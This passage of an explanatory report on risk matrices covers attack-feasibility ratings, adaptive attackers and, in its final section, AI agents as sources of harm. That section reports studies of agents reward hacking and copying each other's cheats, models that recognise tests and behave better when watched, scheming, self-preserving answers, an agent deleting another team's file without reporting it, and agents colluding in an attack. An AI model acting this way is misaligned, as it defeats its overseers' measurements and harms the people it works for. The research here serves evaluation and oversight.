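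Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, defends matrices more warmly. He argues that a matrix gives a workshop quick results when hard data are lacking, keeps participants focused, and starts a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. In his view, a risk among the ten most serious needs attention whether it is third or fourth. Talbot accepts Cox's criticisms but replies that most apply only when people use a matrix on its own. He wants users to compare the costs and benefits of remedies separately, and leaves the choice of remedy to the risk manager.

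Talbot gives an invented example in which assessors rate the risk of someone slipping on water from a leaking pipe in an office kitchen and suffering a minor injury. They first rate it "Unlikely", then check the incident reports and find that it has happened more than seven times in ten years. They also realise that an internal committee would look into the injury, so they raise the severity too, and the overall rating goes from Very Low to Low. The exercise was useful because it made them check the records, but the rating hardly mattered since, as Talbot points out, the cost of a plumber is likely to be insignificant.

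Talbot's defence depends on precise descriptions of each risk. "Compromise of sensitive information" could mean that a competitor steals a secret or that an employee posts the wrong file online, so he asks assessors to specify the consequence, the asset, the source of the threat and the event. If likelihood and consequence are also well defined, he expects independent teams to reach similar, if not identical, rankings. The pod workshop only partly supports this. The groups had two specified events and, later, detailed rules, but still disagreed on one of the hazards. However, some participants asked for more information about the situation, which is what Talbot recommends.

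Talbot adds the two labels in his matrix and wrongly claims that multiplying them would give the same priorities. A risk with labels 5 and 1 ranks above one with labels 2 and 3 when the labels are added (6 against 5), but below it when they are multiplied (5 against 6).

Another argument for categories is that they avoid false precision. An estimate of 3.7% can look like a measurement when it is only a guess. But a range such as 1–10% also conveys doubt, and readers are less likely to misunderstand it than a verbal category. Budescu and colleagues suspect that readers' interpretations of the IPCC's words often vary more than the scientists' own opinions. Organisations can also get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, where analysts wrote phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Some resisted at first because the figures might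 look like scientific measurements, but they adapted, and the unit paid more attention to its judgements.

A completed matrix also leaves a record for others to challenge. This is an advantage over a manager's private hunch, but a hazard's position on the grid does not show the assumptions behind it. In the pod workshop, the researchers learned why the groups disagreed by asking each moderator to explain the ratings. An organisation could get more from its matrix by having people rate each hazard independently and write down their reasons before discussing it.

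### Do matrices improve decisions?

Very few experiments have tested how people use matrices. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) found little earlier work and ran two online experiments in which 2,699 members of the British public compared hypothetical flood risks using either a matrix or a short paragraph of text. These experiments are behind the Winton Centre's redesigned matrix, whose cells get larger as the risk increases.

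In the first experiment, people with an ordinary matrix got an average of 7.6 out of 18 comparisons right, and people with text got 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. People with the redesigned matrix averaged 7.75, which was slightly but statistically significantly better than text.

In the second experiment, some participants saw the labels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, to match the fivefold steps of the British likelihood scale. They scored 10.4 on average, compared with 7.6 for the others. The new labels helped people who read text as much as they helped people who used a grid. With a separate key, the text group scored 10.9 and the ordinary matrix group 10.3. Matrices had a modest advantage once the researchers included simpler questions, such as which of two risks was more likely. The larger cells did not significantly improve on ordinary ones in either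 experiment.

Logarithmic axes reduce ranking errors only if people can read them, and even specialists find this hard. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales, compared with 93% for ordinary scales. Labels that show the size of each step are therefore worth adding to any logarithmic matrix.

These experiments measured whether members of the public understood one or two risks at a time. They don't show whether a company that uses a matrix prevents more accidents than one that uses numbers or no formal method. A direct test would give similar teams the same hazards and budget, randomly assign them different methods, and compare the losses they prevented. Such evidence is extremely scarce, so neither defenders nor critics can show how matrices affect real decisions.

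Hubbard argues that scoring methods may make many decisions far worse than unaided judgement would. The evidence Eight to Late reports for this mostly concerns errors in the scores, not the decisions that followed. The same article cites research in which simple scoring formulas outperformed doctors' intuition, because people are better at identifying the important factors than at combining them. But researchers had checked those formulas against what happened to patients. Organisations rarely check a matrix this way, and for catastrophes they may have no outcomes to check against. Users' satisfaction is also weak evidence that a matrix works, since Hubbard reports that people can become convinced a method is working even when it is ineffective.

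### Screening a risk and accepting it

The case for the matrix is strongest when people use it to screen risks. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, screening can include deciding which risks need no further consideration for now. Assessors who rate a minor hazard too high lose some time studying it, but rating a serious hazard too low is worse because people may never look at it again. An organisation can reduce this danger by having several people or teams rate each hazard and studying any hazard that at least one of them rates high. In round 2 of the pod workshop, this rule would have sent the collision for further study even though one group had given it the lowest grade.

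Deciding whether a catastrophic risk is acceptable is a different task. Jensen (2024), in *Seven Attributes of RISK ASSESSMENT MATRIXES*, lists deciding whether remaining risks are acceptable as one use of a matrix. But he reports that because accurate values matter so much in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and space travel, they use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks accidents into chains of events and estimates their probabilities.

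A category can be too wide to show whether a risk is within a limit. For example, a "Remote" band from one in a million to one in a thousand a year contains the British nuclear industry's limit of one in 10,000. The risk from a plant rated "Remote" could therefore be above or below the limit, even if every assessor agrees on the rating. An AI developer that follows the IPCC's definitions could call an attack with more than 50 deaths "unlikely" whether it put the chance at 30% or 0.1%.

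## Why the likelihood of an attack does not stay where it was rated

Even if assessors agreed on an exact, correct likelihood for an attack, it could be wrong a year later. One reason is that knowledge and tools spread, which makes the attack easier whatever the defender does. Attackers also change their plans in response to what the defender has done or what they expect the defender to do. Frequent updates can keep up with the spread of knowledge and tools, but they don't solve the second problem, because attackers can react to each update too.

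### How a feasibility rating ages

The car industry's attack-potential method gives an attack points for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment it requires. Breier and Hou point out that the points for time and skill depend on what experts know on the day of the rating, so the score falls once someone publishes a method that others can copy. For example, briefly disturbing a chip's power supply can make it skip the check that protects its memory. This attack scores 14 points (medium feasibility) for the first attacker and 8 (high) for someone who copies it. The equipment can cost only tens of dollars.

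In Breier and Hou's examples, publication lowers an attack's score by up to 16 points, while the medium band is 6 points wide and the low band 5. One conference talk can therefore move an attack from very low feasibility to high. Breier and Hou want carmakers to reopen a decision whenever someone publishes an attack on a family of components used in the car. They also propose rating every attack from the start by how hard it would be for someone copying it. This keeps the score accurate for longer, but it does not account for tools that let copiers work faster or with less skill.

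AI could be such a tool. Suppose an attack takes several experts five months, using public information and standard equipment on a car they own. It scores 8 for expertise and 17 for time, and the total of 25 means its feasibility is very low. If an AI model let one proficient person do the same work in three weeks, the score would be 3 + 4 = 7, and the feasibility would be high. If the attack could cause a fatal crash, its risk value would rise from 2 to 5 with no change to the car.

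AI models' general progress makes such a change plausible. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks. It is doubling about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would reach 160 hours, a working month, in about nine months. The tasks are mostly ordinary software work, not break-ins, so these figures can't be copied into a feasibility table. But a model that succeeds half the time may be good enough for an attacker who can try again.

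Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that AI recently helped find sweeping vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. The security startup Calif said it had used AI to help uncover a flaw in Java, which many large companies depend on. Defenders benefit from these discoveries if they fix the flaws in time, but Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the reporters that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them.

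A security patch can also help attackers. According to Grantham-Philips and colleagues' summary of the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), hackers use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, then attack systems that lack the patch. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, adds that some groups run several AI agents together to speed up multi-stage break-ins. So when a software company releases a patch, the risk falls for customers who install it and may rise for those who wait. Some have reason to wait, because patches can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed patching for an outage at the National Security Agency in November 2026.

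These reports show whether attacks are getting easier or harder, but not how many points a particular attack on a car should lose. A carmaker could find that out by timing people attempting the same attack with and without AI.

A change in likelihood is easier to see in a percentage than in a category. Each band in the British register covers a fivefold range, so an attack whose likelihood doubled every year would take about 2.3 years to climb the width of one band. Assessors might see no change in its rating for two annual reviews, though they would see a change in the percentage at the first.

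### Updating a vehicle's ratings

Reassessing every attack on every car by hand is slow, so some researchers want to automate the work. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes DefenseWeaver, a tool that scores each step of an attack on the standard's five factors and gives the whole path the score of its hardest step. A tool like this makes frequent updates practical, but the new scores will still be out of date if they rely on outdated assumptions about attackers' time and skill.

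*PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) searches social media for fresh evidence about attackers. Its prototype starts from hashtags such as #dpfdelete and #chiptuning, collects Twitter posts about a type of vehicle in a region, and scores each attack by how many views and interactions the posts get. It then adjusts the example weights in ISO/SAE 21434, but only for attacks that the vehicle's owner approves of, such as paying a workshop to alter the engine's software, because most attacks discussed on social media are of this kind.

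The standard's attack-vector method gives a very low rating to altering an engine's software through physical access, yet owners often have this done. The prototype raised the rating. The rating changed again when the researchers used only recent posts, because tuners had largely moved from physical access to the diagnostic port inside the cabin. Old posts describe methods that people have abandoned, but a short period leaves fewer posts to count.

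The framework also estimates how much an attacker can afford to spend. Some owners of excavators pay for a device that disables the diesel particulate filter, which cleans the exhaust. For one major manufacturer in Europe, Oberti and colleagues estimate 1,406 potential buyers a year and an average price of €360, a market worth about €506,000. The seller keeps €310 per device after variable costs. With three sellers sharing the market equally, each can recover this much in development costs:

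1,406 × €310 ÷ 3 ≈ €145,000

They conclude that the manufacturer should design the filter's protection to withstand an investment of that size. This approach accounts for the attacker's motive, which a feasibility rating leaves out. But the size of the investment depends heavily on the number of sellers and how long they sell the device. A single seller could recover about €436,000 in a year, and one who expected to sell the same device for three years could spend three times that.

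Oberti and colleagues do not yet validate their results automatically, and they warn that attackers could poison the data with false posts. Sellers who learned that manufacturers were watching a hashtag could move to a private channel. The index would then fall while the tampering continued, and a manufacturer might relax its defences.

### Rankings that change the attacker's choice

An attacker who knows the defender's assessment can make it wrong. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a simple example. Cox also set the three conditions for a consistent matrix.

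Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, judging by how difficult each is to carry out. An attacker who knows the ranking skips the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to succeed. The attacker carries out the one in the middle. The two attacks the experts rated most likely now have no chance of happening. Reordering the list can't put this attacker's choice at the top, because the attacker will again pick whichever attack is in the middle.

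If an attacker has little idea which attack would work and trusts the defender's experts to know, the attacker will carry out whichever attack the experts rank as most likely to succeed. Every ranking then comes true, and Brown and Cox note that a random number generator would predict attacks as well as the experts do. The experts could therefore have a perfect record of predictions without knowing anything about attacks.

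Exact probabilities have the same weakness as ranks. Suppose the chance that a gang raids a warehouse is 50% minus half of the owner's published estimate, because a higher estimate leads to more guards. An estimate of 50% makes the real chance 25%, and an estimate of 0% makes it 50%. The only estimate that matches the real chance is one third. To find it, the owner has to know how the gang reacts to estimates as well as how often it has attacked before.

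Attackers can respond to a defence without reading the risk assessment behind it, as the burglar in the earlier example did after noticing the householder's new lock. Few attackers read risk assessments, and organisations can keep them secret, but attackers can see guards and cameras, and they can guess that a defender gives priority to what it values most.

An attacker who knows nothing about the assessment can still choose when to strike. Brown and Cox describe one who attacks only on a day when the chance of success meets a chosen threshold. Suppose the daily chance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. An attacker who waits for at least 50% will wait two days on average and succeed 75% of the time. One who waits for at least 90% will wait ten days on average and succeed 95% of the time. The target and its defences are the same in both cases, so an assessor who studies only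 the target can't work out how likely an attack is to succeed.

### An attacker who does some research

In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker knows nothing about the defender's assessment and does not react to the defences. The attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks, A or B, and wants only to succeed. Both sides know that A has a 30% chance of success and B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or split the budget and cut the deaths from each to 200,000.

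A conventional analysis predicts attack B, because it is twice as likely to succeed, and recommends spending the whole budget on defending against B. That is correct if the attacker learns nothing more, since defending only against B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 expected lives, while splitting the budget would save 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000.

But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that the answer is yes, and the attacker goes ahead with B. There is a 40% chance that it is no, and the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Defending only B still saves 540,000 lives, all of them in the cases where B would have worked. Splitting the budget saves lives in both cases:

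0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 480,000 + 96,000 = 576,000

The better choice is now to split the budget, although the defender's knowledge of the two attacks is the same as before. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can find out whether each attack will work, picks A if both will, and stays at home if neither will. The chance of attack A is then 0.3, and the chance of attack B is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Working out the lives saved in the same way gives:

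| What the attacker can find out | Chance of attack A | Chance of attack B | Saved by defending only B | Saved by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

Brown and Cox call the pairs of attack probabilities an uncertainty set, meaning that every pair is consistent with what the defender knows. (One sentence of their article lists the possible values for A as 0.3, 0.4 or 1, but their calculation gives 0 instead of 1.) A defender who can't tell which row applies might reasonably split the budget, since that saves at least 480,000 lives in every row, while defending only B may save as few as 378,000.

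The defender spends the money badly even though the 30% and 60% are exact and correct, so the error does not come from category boundaries. A matrix with a band from 10% to 100% would have put both attacks in the same cell, and a defender who split the budget because of the tie would have made the better choice by luck.

In Brown and Cox's example, the expected number of deaths before any defence is higher when the attacker can research both attacks. Research lowers the chance of an attack to 72%, but every attack that goes ahead succeeds. Without research, the attacker always tries B and succeeds only 60% of the time. These numbers don't support Brown and Cox's conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest with research because there may then be no attack at all. Discouraging attackers may still be worthwhile, but helping them choose between attacks is a poor way to do it.

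### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

Many American assessments of terrorism multiply three factors instead of two:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

RAND, an American research organisation, defines threat in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005) as the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a given period, such as a radiological attack on a city's football stadium within a year. Vulnerability is the probability that such an attack causes damage, and consequence is the amount of damage. Threat covers intent, which the car industry's feasibility rating omits. It is also the factor most affected when an attacker changes plans.

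Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that the formula does not adjust for correlations between its factors. Suppose a depot has guards on half of all nights. A raid succeeds 10% of the time when they are there and 90% when they aren't, so average vulnerability is 50%. If the chance of a raid this year is 10%, the formula multiplies the two to get a 5% chance of a successful raid. But a gang that knows the rota will come on an unguarded night, so the actual chance is 10% × 90% = 9%. A second depot has the same security every night. Its vulnerability is 50% and its chance of a raid is 14%, so its chance of a successful raid is 7%. The formula ranks the second depot above the first, although the first has the greater risk.

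In principle, the formula can give the correct expected loss. An analyst who asked how vulnerable the depot is *when raiders come* would have rated its vulnerability at 90% and got the right product. The mistake is to rate each factor as if it were independent of the others. People who rate likelihood and severity separately for a matrix can make the same mistake, for instance if terrorists prefer the days when a station is most crowded.

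Cox also objects that risks estimated with the formula cannot simply be added together. Brown and Cox make a related point about electricity grids, where an analyst has to study the whole network to find out whether an attack on a substation would cause a blackout. Losing two substations together might be disastrous even if losing either one alone would be harmless.

Even a correct product can be a bad guide to what the defender should do next. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, the defender has records of past attacks but doesn't know that some of the attackers were elite and others ordinary:

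| | Successful A attacks | Successful B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is about twice as likely as A to succeed for both groups. The defender sees only the bottom row, where A succeeds four times as often only because the elite attackers mostly chose it, and concludes that A is more dangerous. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and everyone switches to B, the share of all attacks that succeed will rise from 29% to about 49%.

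The example does not explain why elite attackers chose A a thousand times when B was easier. They may have wanted something only A could give them, and so might not switch. The 91% figure is also based on only 11 attacks. But the arithmetic is correct, and more decimal places in the bottom row would not have helped the defender.

### Can analysts allow for what attackers know?

Brown and Cox were answering a 2010 article in the journal *Risk Analysis* by Barry Ezell and four colleagues, who defended probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism. Brown and Cox quote them as considering expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". Ezell and his colleagues hold that all probabilities depend on what the assessor currently knows. On this view, rating a terrorist group is not fundamentally different from rating a valve, because the analyst and the engineer are both stating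 how likely something is on the evidence they have.

Ezell and Collins (2011) replied to the criticism in *Letter to the Editor*. Brown and Cox (2011) quote and answer their main points in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell and Collins say it is obvious that intelligence analysts estimating the probability of an attack consider what terrorists know. They argue that toy examples do not prove "that the methods would scale" to real terrorism analysis. They also complain that Brown and Cox only repackaged limits the 2010 article had already acknowledged.

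In the two-target example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the attacker can find out whether an attack on B would work, and that otherwise the attacker learns nothing. Defending only B saves 540,000 lives in either case. Splitting the defence saves 576,000 if the attacker can find out and 480,000 if not, an average of 528,000, so the analyst should defend only B. Splitting becomes better once the chance that the attacker can find out is above 62.5%. Ordinary conditional probability can therefore handle the problem, as Ezell and his colleagues say, if the analyst includes the attacker's research. Brown and Cox agree that analysts can and should model what attackers may learn, but they object that the usual assessment gives each attack only a single probability.

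Brown and Cox argue in their rejoinder that nobody can take account of knowledge they don't have. That is too strong as a general claim, because a poker player who can't see an opponent's cards can still estimate the chance of a pair of aces. But the player knows which cards are in the pack, and an analyst has no such list of the weaknesses a terrorist group might discover. The analyst can state a probability of 62.5%, but may have little evidence for choosing it over 30% or 90%.

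Brown and Cox defend their toy examples by saying that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right that a formula that fails with two targets is not reliable in general. But their examples don't show how often the formula misleads real agencies, or address the complaint that a better method must also work for thousands of targets.

The remaining dispute is about how well experts predict what adversaries will do. Brown and Cox conclude from Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political judgement that experts' probabilities for such events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell and Collins point to a military programme for predicting crises, whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox reply that, according to an evaluation of that programme, simple models could come close to those standards mostly by predicting that current conflicts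 would continue. Suppose 20 of 100 countries are in conflict, and over the next year two conflicts end and two begin elsewhere. A forecast of no change would be right for 96 countries but miss all four changes. High accuracy on calm and continuing cases is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict an attacker's next move.

The US government had already received similar criticism from its own advisers. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed a bioterrorism assessment that ranked biological agents by risk. *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* describes a method that used an event tree, a diagram with branches for whether a group starts an attack, which target and agent it chooses, and what follows. The assessment gave each branch a probability and measured consequences in expected deaths.

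The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review by outside experts, found that the department's method did not treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries. If a probability tree gives a group a fixed 30% chance of choosing anthrax, that figure stays at 30% after the government stockpiles a vaccine, even though the vaccine gives the group a reason to choose something else. The review also found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and models far more detailed than the data could support. Better arithmetic and simpler models could fix those problems, but they would not make the modelled terrorists respond to defences.

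Brown and Cox reported in 2011 that the department still required grant applicants to submit risk matrices that set threat against consequence. RAND reasoned that grants should ideally fund whatever reduces risk most per dollar, but that neither the methods nor the data for this existed, so giving more to places at higher risk was the next best option. This is reasonable if those places also have more useful things to spend money on. RAND recommended combining several risk estimates rather than relying on a single best one, so that the division of money would not be badly wrong under any plausible estimate. The estimates still don't show where attackers will go once the money is spent.

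### When past frequencies are good enough

Human threats can still be predictable when many people act independently. If about 1,400 excavator owners a year tamper with their filters, each for their own reasons, chance alone will usually move the total by only about 40, or 3%. If one owner reads the manufacturer's risk assessment and decides against tampering, the total barely changes. The manufacturer can therefore forecast this year's count from last year's and expect to be roughly right, as an insurer can with car thefts.

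Such forecasts work when many people attack often, decide independently and gain about the same from it each year. Although attackers still change their methods, as the tuners did when they moved to the diagnostic port, with hundreds of cases a year the change soon appears in the data, and the manufacturer can correct the estimate before the losses become very large.

A single group planning one catastrophic attack meets none of these conditions. If the yearly chance of an attack is 5%, there is a 77% chance of seeing none in five years, and if it is 10%, there is still a 59% chance. Five years without an attack are therefore little evidence of which figure is right. The attack itself may be the first clear evidence that the group has changed its plan.

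Cybercrime has usually been closer to car theft than to terrorism, since many criminals try many targets every day. AI tools could make past frequencies less reliable even for cybercrime. If thousands of criminals rely on the same few tools, last year's count would reflect what the old versions could do, and an improvement to one tool can change what all those criminals do in the same week.

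## When an AI agent is the source of the harm

An update to one AI model can also change the behaviour of thousands of agents, even if no criminal is using them. A company might run copies of the same model to answer customers, change bookings and pay refunds, and any copy might make a costly mistake or break the rules to finish a task. An assessor rating this risk on a matrix has to pick one likelihood, which is hard because it depends on how much work the agents do, whether they fail together, which model and instructions they run on, and whether they behave the same way in tests as in real use.

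### Per step, per task and per day

Suppose a company's AI agents do serious damage in one task out of a million. That rate per task counts as rare on almost any likelihood scale, but if the agents complete ten million tasks a day, the company should expect ten serious incidents a day. The American military standard accounts for this by describing likelihood separately for fleets, but a company can add agents much faster than an air force can add aircraft. If the number of tasks grows tenfold in a year and the rate per task stays the same, the number of incidents also grows tenfold. An assessor who records the rate per task and the number of tasks separately can update the total whenever the workload changes.

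A task also consists of steps, such as reading a file, running a program or sending a payment. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies the formula for repeated tries to these steps, using the same small hazard (probability of a harmful action) for each step.

Under a formula from Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the US Federal Reserve System, doubling the number of steps in a task slightly less than doubles the chance of at least one harmful action. They write that the chance rises "super-linearly", which would mean that it more than doubles. If the chance over the original task is P, the chance over a task twice as long is 2P − P², because a task with harmful actions in both halves counts only once. With their example hazard of 0.4% per step, the chance is 4.7% over 12 steps and 9.2% over 24.

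Doubling the number of steps does double the expected number of harmful actions. The chance of at least one would grow more than proportionally only if later steps were more dangerous than earlier ones, for example because an agent builds on its own mistakes. If the hazard were 0.4% at each of the first 12 steps and 0.8% at each of the next 12, the chance over all 24 would be 13.5%, almost three times the chance over the first 12. But Nagaraj and Lee's formula keeps the hazard constant.

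### A thousand copies of one model

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of an agent, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, one copy fails per day. The copies might fail for separate reasons, or a single trigger, such as a faulty update, might make them all fail at once:

| | Separate reasons | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
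| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more | about 1 in 10 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all thousand fail | practically zero | 0.1% |

An assessor who rated the chance of at least one failure would rate the shared trigger as far less likely than the separate failures, although only the trigger is likely to stop the whole business. An assessor who rated the chance of ten or more failures but wrongly assumed that the copies fail independently would underestimate that chance by a factor of about 10,000. Testing may not reveal the mistake. If the trigger depends on the day, a thousand test runs in one afternoon will almost certainly all succeed, but they count as only one observation of the trigger.

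Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting how many agents depend on any one model. If half the agents ran on a second model with an independent trigger, the chance that all thousand fail would drop from one in a thousand to one in a million. The chance that at least 500 fail would double to 0.2%, and the average would still be one failure per day. The split is an improvement if losing all the agents is more than twice as bad as losing half.

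Agents can also fail together because they influence each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

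In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Imitation is a likelier explanation than some other condition that neighbours share, because Vaid's remaining experiments controlled what each agent saw. An assessor therefore can't apply the 2% rate to the whole network, which would predict about five cheating agents, because each agent that cheats raises the chance that another will.

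METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with each other when they should have worked in isolation. Of these, 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If each agent had decided independently, with a 10% chance of attacking, the chance of 700 attackers would have been practically zero. According to METR, the agents also reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so cooperation increased what they could do as well as how many took part.

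### Different models, different rates

Even a single agent has no typical likelihood of misconduct. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to list how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The lowest share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, is 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

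With the British risk register's band boundaries, 0.8% and 62.8% are three bands apart. The figures are also imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, which covers parts of two bands. More runs would narrow the interval.

The choice of scenarios also affects the measured rate. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Most of Fable 5.2's cheating occurred in two environments, and its rate was about zero in nearly all the others. The 10% average would therefore be much too low for a company whose work resembled those two environments and much too high for most other companies.

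Instructions also affect how often agents cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the strictest warning, but four models cheated more when warned. Whether a rating of "likely" is accurate therefore depends on the model, its instructions and the kind of work, so the rating needs to name all three.

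### When a model recognises a test

All of these rates come from tests, and many models can tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each developer's family, the newest model scored highest. Because the models were asked to make this judgement, the scores don't show whether they would think about it unprompted or act on it.

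If they do act on it, the measured rate is biased. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate a when it takes the situation for a test and at rate b when it doesn't, and it recognises a share r of the tests. The measured rate is then:

r × a + (1 − r) × b

peralice gives an example of a and b. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but only in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. If the model recognised 80% of tests without being told, developers would measure a rate of about 12%. If it mistook only 5% of real tasks for tests, the rate in real use would be about 33%. Running more tests would make the 12% more precise without bringing it any closer to 33%.

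peralice calls these results very tentative. They come from a few days' work on an environment chosen because the models cheat in it, and the same sentence barely changed the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. There is other evidence that the effect is real in some models. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested led to more covert behaviour, and introducing such reasoning led to less.

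Vishwarupe and colleagues also prove that an average score can't reveal the bias. A model that always misbehaves in tests and never in real use has the same average over the two settings as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. To find the difference, a tester has to compare the two settings directly. In their worked example, a developer considers a model safe if it schemes in at most 10% of real cases. The model schemes in 5% of tests, so it seems to pass, but it schemes in 25% of real cases.

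The bias can also run the other way. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it has detected that its actions there have no consequences. A model recognising a test doesn't always make the result unreliable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that if the task itself looks like a test, the same task should arouse the same suspicion in real use, so the result still applies. The result is unreliable when the suspicion comes from something that exists only in the test environment.

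*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a measurement that seems reliable. When the researchers altered the internal activity of one of Nvidia's models to suppress its awareness of being tested, its rate of self-preserving answers hardly changed. Strengthening that awareness lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. The formula predicts both results if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test (a is below b) but rarely recognized this one (r is close to zero).

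Developers sometimes publish how often a model recognises tests without saying how this affects its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model found internal signs that Claude took the situation for a test and that this shaped a choice it made (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without one, a reader who sees a low rate of misconduct can't tell how much to adjust that rate.

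### Siding with the grader

Training can make a model's good behaviour depend on what it predicts will be rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a grader, often an automated program, scores what the model does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These two kinds of behaviour look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

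Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty. They trained a second copy of each on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

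| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, but they do show that a good test result might prove little. A tester would measure a rate of 9% if the late version believed its grader rewarded honesty, but that rate would hold only while the model kept that belief.

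### When likelihood and severity rise together

A matrix treats likelihood and severity as separate ratings, but an agent's capability affects both. Suppose two agents each try to exceed their permissions in 1% of tasks. The weaker one succeeds in 1% of its attempts and does £10,000 of damage each time. The stronger one succeeds in half of its attempts and does £1 million of damage each time. The expected loss per task is £1 for the weaker agent and £5,000 for the stronger. An assessor who raised the likelihood after an upgrade but kept the old severity would estimate the loss at £50 per task.

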